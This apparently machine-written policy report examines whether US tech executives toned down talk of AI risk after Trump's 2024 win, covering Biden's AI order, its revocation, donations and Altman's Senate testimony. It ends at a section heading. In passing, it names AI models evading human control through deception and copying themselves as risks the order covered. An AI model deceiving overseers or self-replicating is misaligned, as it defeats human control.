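# Big-tech executives, the second Trump administration and the language of AI risk

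## Biden's AI order, its revocation and the administration's objections to "AI safety"

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 US presidential election, the heads of the largest American technology companies donated to his inauguration, visited him and pledged large investments. Many of them also talked less in public about the dangers of AI and more about growth and American leadership, while the new administration scrapped Biden's AI policy and openly scorned "AI safety". Did the executives change their language to suit the administration, or do commercial motives, their own convictions or the industry's influence over the government explain the change better?

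"Big-tech executives" here means the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Microsoft (Satya Nadella), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Amazon (Andy Jassy, along with founder Jeff Bezos), Apple (Tim Cook, throughout 2025) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), whose chips most AI developers rely on. Three younger companies serve as comparisons: Sam Altman's OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei's Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Elon Musk's xAI. The main government figures besides Trump are Vice President JD Vance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. "Risk language" means what executives say in public about serious harm from AI and the need for rules or caution.

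The administration defined its own position largely against one document, an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

### What Biden's AI order required

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's was Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It lists eight principles, of which only the first is specifically about safety and security. The rest concern competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. That breadth mattered later because a critic who disliked the civil rights passages could reject the weapons-related testing along with them.

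Section 4 sets out the duties on AI companies, which applied to what Biden called "dual-use foundation models". Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and works across a wide range of tasks. It also performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The official definition thus included loss of control, which many people still regarded as science fiction in 2023, alongside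 threats such as chemical weapons. A model counted even if its maker had fitted safeguards against these uses.

A definition like that is hard to apply, so Biden added a numerical test to be used until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any computing cluster in a single data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running nonstop at its peak, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, and only a developer with a great deal of money trains on that scale.

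Biden told the Commerce Secretary to impose the reporting duties within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over private industry for national defense. A company that was developing such a model, or had shown that it intended to, had to report continually on its training activities and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what it had done to fix the problems. Until the government issued testing guidance, the company had to report any tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the possibility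 that the model might copy or spread itself. Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

Section 4 of Biden's order did not require models to pass a test before release. A developer whose model did badly in testing had to tell the government but could then release the model.

Other provisions dealt with foreigners who rent American computing power. For these, Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and asked the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help in cyberattacks. The rules would have created new paperwork for Amazon, Microsoft and Google as cloud providers, in addition to any obligations they had as AI developers.

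The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had 270 days to write the testing guidance. NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute worked to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them. Its staff also did evaluations, but the power to compel reports lay with the Commerce Secretary.

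### From the platform promise to the replacement order

Trump promised to cancel the order at a rally in late 2023, within weeks of its signing. In July 2024 the Republican Party repeated the promise in the economic chapter of its platform, which called the order "dangerous" and said that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". It said Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Any executive who dealt with Trump after the election had therefore known his party's position for at least four months.

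It was less clear how much a repeal would change. *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (Defense One, 2024) collected reactions to the platform. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures thought the order had bipartisan support and described it as mostly "information gathering". An unnamed source at a technology trade association noted that many of its deadlines had already passed, so reversing it would "likely be inconsequential" apart from the continuing reports under the Defense Production Act. In a fall 2023 Ipsos poll, more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, including tests and standards for safe AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden, saying his 110-page order had politicized the issue and derailed legislation that both parties might have backed. Defense One also cited a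 Politico report that some technology companies and some Republicans were trying to stop the use of the Defense Production Act, which means that part of the industry opposed the order's one compulsory element well before Trump returned to office.

Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, by revoking Biden's AI order in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document covered much more than AI, and its statement of purpose starts with diversity programs and the border. Trump later put the number of Biden orders and memoranda it rescinded at 78, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Because the AI order had drawn on emergency powers, he also had to notify Congress, which the White House (2025) did in a letter to the Speaker of the House on March 17.

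Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump set out his own policy in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order, barely more than a page long, commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "risk" does not appear in it, and "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order. Trump told his advisers, including the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (the post that Sacks held), to write an action plan within 180 days. He also told them to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of the new policy, which the agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind. This left agencies room to keep work that did not conflict with "dominance".

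### Paris, the renaming and the Action Plan

Vance made the best-known statement of the new position on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Britain had hosted the first summit in the series, in 2023, as the AI Safety Summit. Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". In the line people quoted most afterwards, he said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and he went on to say it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories (transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

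Company heads were in the audience for Vice President Vance's speech. An Associated Press photograph on the site of News4JAX (2025) shows Google's Pichai listening from his seat at the Grand Palais. Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that too many leaders of the AI industry "really miss the point" when they talk about the fear of replacing workers. He was telling executives that one of their own warnings was wrong. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States was also absent from the joint statement that more than 60 nations signed at the summit.

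On June 3, Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in the government. In a sign of the new priorities, it would also take on an unusual role for a testing laboratory, representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

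Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the new name as a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The Department of Commerce's published list of duties partly supports both readings, since it includes most of the testing work and a good deal of trade promotion.

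The action plan Trump had ordered, *Winning the Race*, came out on July 23, 2025. It contains more than 90 policy actions, according to a White House (2025) release. The introduction, which researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. Much of the plan is about data centers, electricity, exports and workers, but its first recommendations are about regulation. Under these, agencies would look for rules that hinder AI, consider a state's AI laws before sending it AI-related money, and review Federal Trade Commission investigations from the Biden years for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

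### The stated case against "AI safety"

Across these documents and speeches the administration made three complaints, and they do not all hit the same target.

Vance argued in Paris that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already have an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. The economic idea is reasonable, since a large company can absorb compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. But it is a weak criticism of Biden's order, whose provisional threshold of 10^26 operations put the reporting duties on the richest developers and spared the startups and graduate students Vance said he wanted to protect. The argument works better as a prediction, because a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies every year as computing gets cheaper.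 It also put executives in an awkward position, because Vance had given people a reason to distrust any request for safety rules from the head of a company such as Google or Microsoft.

The complaint about censorship appears in nearly all of the objections, including the platform's references to free speech, the replacement order's phrase "engineered social agendas" and Lutnick's statement. Vance cited image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He thought developers had built unpopular social agendas into their products, and said his government would ensure that American AI never restricted citizens' right to free speech. Biden's order gave critics some basis for the complaint, since it named bias and disinformation among AI's harms and one of its eight principles tied AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights".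 But Defense One noted that the order left social media moderation alone, apart from a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content, and the reports that section 4 required from companies concerned weapons, hacking, model security and loss of control. The administration's speakers did not separate these security concerns from the dispute over bias and speech. They used "AI safety" in a way that could cover both testing whether a model would help with bioweapons and controlling how a chatbot presents history, and it was not always clear which they were rejecting.

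The administration also objected on grounds of competition with foreign rivals, above all China. In Paris, Vance spoke of "hostile foreign adversaries" that use AI to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech, and warned that more than the American economy would suffer if the United States chose to hold itself back. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in the copy published by the policy archive AGORA, argues similarly that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. On this view, American caution would benefit the country's rivals. As a criticism of Biden, this overstates his caution, since he had asked for reports and had also wanted the United States to lead. The plan's wording is more careful. It says his order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which comes close to admitting that the order had not created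 one. Trump went further in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed that December, where he called the order his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### What the administration kept

Vance closed his Paris speech by saying that his message did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters". This qualification got much less attention than his remark about hand-wringing. The administration's actions over the following months fit the qualification fairly well.

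CAISI remained part of NIST and continued testing. The Department of Commerce said CAISI would seek voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Two of Biden's three examples of dangerous capabilities are recognizable in that list, but the third, a model that evades human control through deception, is missing. The word "demonstrable" was probably chosen to exclude such risks.

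The Action Plan included more AI safety work than the renaming suggested. In AGORA's copy, it stated that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (frontier systems being the most capable of their time), which makes their behavior hard to predict. It proposed that the Pentagon's research agency work with CAISI on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on ways to keep AI systems under control. The passage reads like the work of an AI safety researcher, although the reason it gives is that the military cannot rely on systems it does not understand. CAISI was also to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for cyber risks and for whether they could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. On biosecurity, the plan was stricter than existing practice. Any institution with federal research funding would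 have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce the rule rather than take suppliers at their word.

Some people who worried about catastrophic risk (mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm) were pleased with the AI Action Plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, put testing frontier models first among the plan's promising recommendations.

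In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the compulsion and the social agenda from federal AI policy. Developers no longer had to report to the government under Biden's order, so they could keep their test results private. NIST was to delete misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its guide to managing AI risk. Agencies were to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

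This left executives more room to talk about AI risk than the speeches implied. A company head who warned in 2025 that AI might help someone build a biological weapon was repeating official policy, but asking for binding rules, predicting mass unemployment or even using the phrase "AI safety" meant contradicting the vice president. If fear of the administration made executives quieter, they should have cut back most on talk of rules and jobs and least on talk of weapons and hacking.

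Some substantive government testing of AI survived, but the published evaluations are mostly of foreign models. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audits the plan's 103 recommendations through August 27, 2026, including the months after the administration changed course that spring. Seven had led to a finished public product, 54 had been partly carried out, and 33 could not be verified from public records. Model evaluation was among the areas that had made more progress. The CAISI evaluations the report names are all of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3), and the Wilson Center could not tell from the public record how agencies use the findings. It also found no new government-wide rule on DNA screening with the enforcement the plan had asked for.

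## Donations, attendance, meetings and investment pledges

The executives' accommodation of Trump, meaning public acts that seek or keep his administration's goodwill, began in November 2024 and continued throughout 2025. Some of these acts cost the companies substantial sums, but others cost almost nothing because the companies were announcing spending they had already planned.

### Visits to Mar-a-Lago

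Zuckerberg was among the first to visit Mar-a-Lago, Trump's resort in Florida, in late November. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple*, a list of donors for Fast Company, Mattson names others who reportedly dined there before the inauguration: Google's Pichai and its co-founder Sergey Brin, Apple's Cook, Bezos, and the heads of TikTok and Netflix. Trump liked to publicize these visits. On December 12 he told CNBC that "Bezos is coming up next week" (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Donates to Trump's Inauguration as Bezos Plans Visit*, 2024). That day, Meta and Amazon confirmed gifts to his inauguration, according to Fortune (2024).

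Nadella and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also went. They met Trump and Musk and reportedly discussed cybersecurity, technology policy and Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure. This account comes from *Big Tech Embraces Trump* by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate power. The paper is hostile to the executives throughout, though much of its material is their own public statements.

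Outsiders know little about what else the guests and their host discussed. Zuckerberg's meeting is the best reported, because Trump's adviser Stephen Miller attended and later told Fox News that Zuckerberg "has been very clear about his desire to be a supporter" of Trump's changes. Public Citizen lists immigration and diversity programs, but not AI, as subjects of that meeting.

### The inaugural gifts

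An inaugural committee raises private money for the ceremonies and parties around a president's swearing-in. American donors may give as much as they like, and the committee must report any gift above $200 to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025), an amended filing from July 31, includes these:

| Donor | Amount | Date received |
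|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, personally | $1,000,000 | December 13, 2024 |
| Amazon | $1,000,000 | December 23, 2024 |
| Meta | $1,000,000 | December 30, 2024 |
| Tim Cook, personally | $1,000,000 | January 3, 2025 |
| Google | $1,000,000 | January 6, 2025 |
| Anthropic | $50,000 | January 8, 2025 |
| Nvidia | $1,000,000 | January 13, 2025 |
| Microsoft | $750,000 | January 13 and 28, 2025 |

News reports often listed Apple and OpenAI as donors, but Cook and Altman gave the money themselves. A Microsoft spokesperson announced a $1 million donation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft donates $1 million to Trump inauguration*, but the committee reported payments of $500,000 and $250,000. The committee's bookkeeping may explain the difference, since NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump’s Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* found that Microsoft and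 Amazon had both told Congress they gave more than the committee had previously reported. Amazon also streamed the ceremony on Prime Video and valued that service at another $1 million.

The committee's net total of $240.6 million was a record. Trump's first inauguration raised $106.8 million in 2017 and Biden's raised $61.8 million in 2021, according to Quartz. But technology companies and their executives, excluding cryptocurrency, gave only about $35 million of the 2025 money, by Public Citizen's count. McDonald's, Delta Air Lines and Goldman Sachs also gave $1 million each, which was roughly the standard contribution for a large company that winter, whether or not it had anything to do with AI.

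The technology companies' own earlier gifts make a better comparison. Fortune reported that in 2017 Microsoft gave $250,000 in cash and the same amount in services, while Facebook (now Meta) gave no cash but provided photo booths and a miniature Oval Office for the party. Google gave $285,000 that year, according to a Newsweek figure reprinted by Today in the Markets. Microsoft gave $500,000 again for Biden in 2021. In 2025 Google more than tripled its 2017 gift, and Microsoft increased its own by half or doubled it, depending on which reported figure is right. Meta gave money to an inauguration for the first time, according to The American Bazaar. These increases are large, but Microsoft gave about $2 million in cash and services for Barack Obama's second inauguration, more than either figure reported for its 2025 gift to Trump.

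A donation to an inauguration does not necessarily mean that a company will support the president's policies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook donated to Trump's first inauguration in 2017. About a week after it, Fortune reported, they spoke out against his ban on immigration from seven mostly Muslim countries. If the same companies were quieter in 2025, their inaugural gifts alone cannot explain it.

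The gifts were small for companies of this size. Amazon, the least profitable of the six in 2024, reported net income of about $59 billion that year, or $1 million roughly every nine minutes. The gifts mattered as public gestures, and declining to give might have attracted more attention than giving did.

Other people in the industry spent far more on Trump. Musk put about $290 million into Trump's 2024 campaign. Tools for Humanity, a startup that Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund, days before the inauguration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife later gave the same fund $25 million. Public Citizen calculates that "Big Tech" has spent $653 million to win favor with Trump and Republicans. Musk and his companies account for $361 million of that, and Jeffrey and Janine Yass, investors in TikTok's Chinese owner, account for another $116 million.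 Nvidia, with $1 million, is the only one of the six big-tech companies in the group's table of election spending, so the total is very little evidence about Pichai, Nadella or Cook.

### Seats at the inauguration

Cold weather forced Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025 into the Capitol Rotunda, where space was limited. Musk, Bezos, Cook, Pichai, Zuckerberg and TikTok's Shou Zi Chew sat directly behind Trump's family, closer to him than his cabinet nominees were, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech favored with better seats than Cabinet nominees at Trump inauguration* (2025). Poynter reported that several Republican governors, including Florida's Ron DeSantis and Georgia's Brian Kemp, had to watch from an overflow room. Altman also attended. Nadella, Huang and Anthropic's Amodei do not appear in Public Citizen's list of attendees.

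The tech executives at Trump's 2025 inauguration had seats usually reserved for relatives, former presidents and other honored guests, according to the Associated Press' *Donald Trump, a Populist President, Flanked by Tech Billionaires* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the organizers changed the seating plan when they moved the event indoors, but the executives' prominence did not result from the move. Four days earlier, Fortune (2025) had relayed reports that Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg would sit together on the outdoor platform among the nominees.

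The picture of those men in a row became the standard image of the industry's turn to Trump. It is limited evidence of what the executives wanted, because the host decides who sits where, and Trump had his own reasons to display them. Asked about the billionaires and Biden's farewell warning of an oligarchy, he said they had "deserted" Biden and added, "They were all with him, every one of them. Now they're all with me."

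### Stargate and the investment pledges

On January 21, Altman joined Trump, Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, to announce Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI data centers. The money was to come from the companies and their investors. Ellison said at the announcement that the first data centers were already under construction in Texas, so some of the building had started before Trump took office. The project later ran into disagreements and delays, according to Public Citizen.

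Stargate set a pattern for 2025 in which company heads announced enormous sums and Trump took some of the credit. The sums covered very different kinds of spending.

Microsoft's $80 billion was the least political of the investment pledges. It was the company's budget for AI data centers in the United States and abroad for a financial year that began in July 2024, four months before the election. Google's $75 billion was similar, a worldwide capital budget for 2025 that the company gave its investors. Both companies would probably have spent this money if Kamala Harris had won.

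Apple pledged $500 billion over four years in February 2025 and raised the figure to $600 billion in August, when Cook visited the White House and gave Trump a plaque with a 24-karat gold base. Public Citizen describes the original $500 billion as mostly the regular cost of running Apple's business. In 2021, under Biden, Apple had announced $430 billion over five years, or $86 billion a year. The February pledge comes to $125 billion a year and the August one to $150 billion. The increase is perhaps substantial, but Apple had already been spending and announcing large amounts under both parties.

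In April 2025 Nvidia said that it and its partners would produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. That figure is the value of the goods, not a sum Nvidia promised to invest. Much of the work would fall to manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, which had announced its Arizona chip plant in 2020, during Trump's first term. Nvidia did commit $5 billion of its own money to Intel, a struggling rival, after the government bought a stake in Intel. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Public Citizen, connected Nvidia's deal with executives' hope of winning favor.

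At a White House dinner in September 2025, Trump asked Zuckerberg how much Meta was investing in the country, and Zuckerberg said at least $600 billion through 2028. A microphone then picked up his apology to the president: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." In January he had announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025. Spread over four years, $600 billion would be $150 billion a year, more than twice that rate. Meta was expanding very fast, and companies do revise such plans upward, but the apology suggests that Zuckerberg had several totals available and was trying to pick the one Trump would like.

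The pledges are weaker evidence of political alignment than their size implies, because AI developers needed data centers whoever was president. Through the pledges, they gave Trump mainly an announcement and their thanks.

### The White House dinner of September 2025

Cook, Pichai, Brin, Nadella, Zuckerberg, Altman and others attended the dinner on September 4, as did David Limp, chief executive of Bezos's space company, Blue Origin. Several guests thanked Trump on camera, and Public Citizen collected their remarks. Altman thanked him for being "a pro-business, pro-innovation President" and called this "a very refreshing change". Cook thanked him for "setting the tone" for Apple's investment. Nadella praised his work on access to foreign markets, and Pichai called July's AI Action Plan "a great start". Brin was grateful that the government was "supporting our companies instead of fighting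 with them".

The quoted remarks contain no mention of any danger from AI, and in several of them the speaker praises policies that helped their own business. But the guests were being polite to a host, and they could hardly have used the occasion to lecture on catastrophic risk. Altman also implicitly criticized Biden, whose party he had donated to for years.

Cook and Huang later attended the British state dinner for Trump. They and Amazon's Jassy also attended a White House dinner for Saudi Arabia's crown prince.

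### Settlements, a documentary and a ballroom

Two of the larger payments of 2025 settled lawsuits that Trump had filed against Meta and Google's YouTube for suspending his accounts after his supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta agreed in January 2025 to pay $25 million, of which $22 million would go to his future presidential library. YouTube settled in September, and $22 million of the settlement went toward the ballroom that Trump was building in place of the East Wing of the White House.

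Companies often settle lawsuits to save trouble, but these settlements were unusual because Trump's legal position looked weak. A federal judge had dismissed his similar suit against Twitter in 2022, ruling that the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies. Meta and Google could afford to fight, and had been doing so. Settling after Trump returned to power is harder to explain as ordinary business than building a data center is, and each payment was more than twenty times the company's inaugural gift. Outside the technology industry, ABC News agreed in December 2024 to give $15 million to Trump's future foundation and museum to settle a defamation suit (Fortune, 2024).

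Amazon had no such lawsuit, but it agreed to pay $40 million to license a documentary about Melania Trump, which she had pitched to Bezos when he met the Trumps before the inauguration. The next-highest offer, from Disney, was $14 million. That is a large gap, though Amazon might have expected to earn the money back from viewers. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 percent of the payment would go directly to Melania Trump, so she stood to receive about $28 million from a company that her husband's government was suing.

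Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also gave undisclosed amounts to the ballroom. In this case, the White House's side approached at least some of the companies. Microsoft told members of Congress that "a fundraiser for the effort" had contacted it, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Min Release New Details on Trump Ballroom Donations by Giant Corporations* (2026). Amazon said it had discussed amounts with the fundraisers from August 2025 and attended a White House event for the project on October 15. It is difficult to say how voluntary a gift is when a fundraiser for the president approaches a company that has cases before his government.

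### What the companies wanted or feared

Every one of these companies had business with the federal government that mattered far more to it than $1 million. Three days before the inauguration, two Democratic senators, Warren and Michael Bennet, wrote to the donors and listed the federal cases and investigations then open. Their letters, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), make clear how much of this had nothing to do with AI:

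- **Google** had lost an antitrust case over its dominance of online search. It planned to appeal, and Trump's Justice Department would handle the government's side.
- **Meta** faced an antitrust suit from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as well as an investigation into its use of financial data.
- **Amazon** was fighting several FTC suits and more than 300 complaints at the federal labor board, while the Justice Department conducted a separate investigation.
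- **Apple** faced an antitrust suit from the Justice Department.
- **Microsoft** was under FTC investigation over competition.
- **OpenAI** was under investigation by the FTC over harm to consumers and by the Securities and Exchange Commission over whether it had misled investors.

Zuckerberg also had a personal reason for caution. In a book published in 2024, Trump threatened to send him to prison for life if Zuckerberg acted illegally in that year's election, as Fortune recalled shortly before the inauguration. A sitting president has some influence over whom prosecutors pursue, so Zuckerberg could not dismiss the threat as campaign talk.

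Tariffs became the main worry for Apple, which makes most of its products in Asia. Around the time of Cook's August visit, the administration announced a 100 percent tariff on computer chips, with an exemption for companies that expanded manufacturing in the United States. Apple's extra $100 billion investment pledge makes sense as a way to qualify for that exemption. Amazon considered showing customers how much tariffs added to prices, and Trump made an angry call to Bezos when he heard. Trump's press secretary called the idea "a hostile and political act". Amazon dropped it, and Trump told reporters that Bezos "solved the problem very quickly". This is one of the clearest cases from 2025 of a company changing what it would tell the public because the president objected.

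Federal export rules limit which foreign customers can buy Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted the rules loosened, especially for China. He attended a MAGA Inc. fundraising dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head. The administration later loosened the restrictions, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the Chinese sales. Public Citizen presents the dinner and the decision as connected, but its only evidence is that the decision came after the dinner.

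Government contracts mattered most to the cloud providers. Amazon gave the administration a $1 billion discount on cloud computing, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold services to the immigration authorities. The known immigration contracts are worth tens of millions of dollars each, which is small for such companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft also wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, the only item on the list that directly concerns AI regulation. Huang spoke out against those laws too.

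Accommodating Trump has had mixed results for the companies. According to Public Citizen, Pichai thanked Trump for the administration's part in reducing the penalties the government sought in the search case. The FTC kept pursuing Meta after the inaugural gift and the $25 million settlement, and Meta's relief came from a federal judge, who ruled in its favor. In January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office still counted Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the ballroom donors with antitrust business before the administration. After a year of gifts, the companies still had legal problems, and therefore still had reason to stay on good terms with the president.

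### The reasons the executives gave

Altman explained his gift by saying that "President Trump will lead our country into the age of AI" and that he was eager to help America stay ahead. When the two senators asked about it, he replied on X that "they never sent me one of these for contributing to democrats", as Axios' *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (2025) reported. The Hill's *Sam Altman claps back at Senate inquiry into Trump inaugural fund donation* also quotes his objection that the gift was personal and that his company had made no decision. His objection was correct as a matter of accounting, but he had justified the gift by reference to AI policy, the subject on which his company depended most.

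A Google spokesperson told Mattson that the company had donated to earlier inaugurations and that its promotion of the livestream followed past practice. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the donation had more than tripled since 2017.

Bezos was more direct about what he hoped for. After meeting Trump, he said the president-elect had "a lot of energy around reducing regulation" and that "if I can help him do that, I'm going to help him". He was speaking of regulation in general. He may well have believed what he said, though the founder of a company being pursued by several federal agencies would also be expected to favor less regulation.

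Members of Congress asked companies that donated to the ballroom whether they expected anything in return. The cable company Comcast said that it did not, while Meta and Nvidia avoided the question in their replies, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

In a speech at the University of Alabama in May 2025, Trump said that the heads of the internet companies had "all hated me in my first term" and were now "kissing my ass". He used the same phrase about Cook in 2026, after the news that Cook was stepping down as Apple's chief executive, when he recalled Cook asking for help during Trump's first term. He wrote that Cook would call, "but never too much, and I would help him where I could".

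## How and when the executives' language about AI risk changed

The donations and visits to Trump began within weeks of the November 2024 election. If executives changed how they talked about AI to please him, their language should have shifted at about the same time. It might have shifted a little earlier, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order and a cautious company could prepare for either winner. A shift in 2023 would be much harder to attribute to Trump.

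"Executives stopped talking about AI risk" can mean three things, which can happen separately. Executives may mention dangers less often. They may keep mentioning dangers but stop asking governments for regulation. Or they may keep the same concern but rename it, such as by saying "security" instead of "safety". An executive who still warns about AI-designed viruses as often as before, but now opposes bills on the subject, has changed only his position on regulation.

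### Altman at the Senate in 2023 and 2025

The fairest comparison is between two statements by one person in similar settings. Altman's Senate testimony provides the best pair, although OpenAI is not one of the six big-tech companies. He testified in May 2023, about a year and a half before the election, and again in May 2025, six months after it.

The Democrat Richard Blumenthal led the Judiciary subcommittee that held the 2023 hearing, subtitled "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman called regulation "essential" and suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. He wanted companies to test such models before release and publish the results, and he raised the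 possibility of international oversight. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do, Altman said he would first create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023).

Much of that statement was about risks. Altman gave separate headings to privacy, children, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. He also discussed job losses and described how an outside group had tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own.

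Altman's written statement for May 8, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), has one short paragraph on safety, three sentences long. It uses the words "safe" and "risk" once each and never uses "regulation". The rest of the statement is about benefits, falling costs, American leadership and data centers ("Infrastructure is destiny"). Yet his predictions had become bolder. He told the senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability in many fields, "during President Trump's time in office". In 2023, when he thought the technology was much further from human level, he had considered it dangerous enough to license.

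In the spoken part of the hearing, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, asked Altman how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman said it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). A license to release a model is a form of prior approval, so he was condemning something close to his own proposal. Fortune (2025) described the testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Gary Marcus (2025), a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry who testified beside Altman in 2023, called it an about-face and quoted Altman's statement from that day that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical".

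Altman did reverse his position on licensing, but the shorthand version overstates the change. Lima-Strong writes in the introduction that Altman rejected proposals that developers "vet their systems" before release, but Cruz had asked about the narrower idea of government approval. Later in the hearing, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no and added that "some policy is good", though he was now "more afraid that it could go too far". He agreed with another Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, that regulation should concentrate on the riskiest uses. Unprompted, he also raised people's growing reliance on chatbots for emotional support and said it needed a lot of attention. He was the least keen of the four witnesses on federal standards. When asked whether the country needed NIST to set them, the other three said yes and Altman said, "I don't think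 we need it. It can be helpful."

The two Senate hearings also differed in focus. Blumenthal's was about rules, whereas Cruz called his "Winning the AI Race", and Altman began by saying he was "very inspired" by Cruz's remarks. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, observed that the discussion had moved "from reining in AI to building it out". Some of the risk language was therefore missing because nobody asked for it. This explains the short safety passage, but it explains less well the change on licensing, where Altman gave a different answer to much the same question.

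### Pichai from 2020 to Paris

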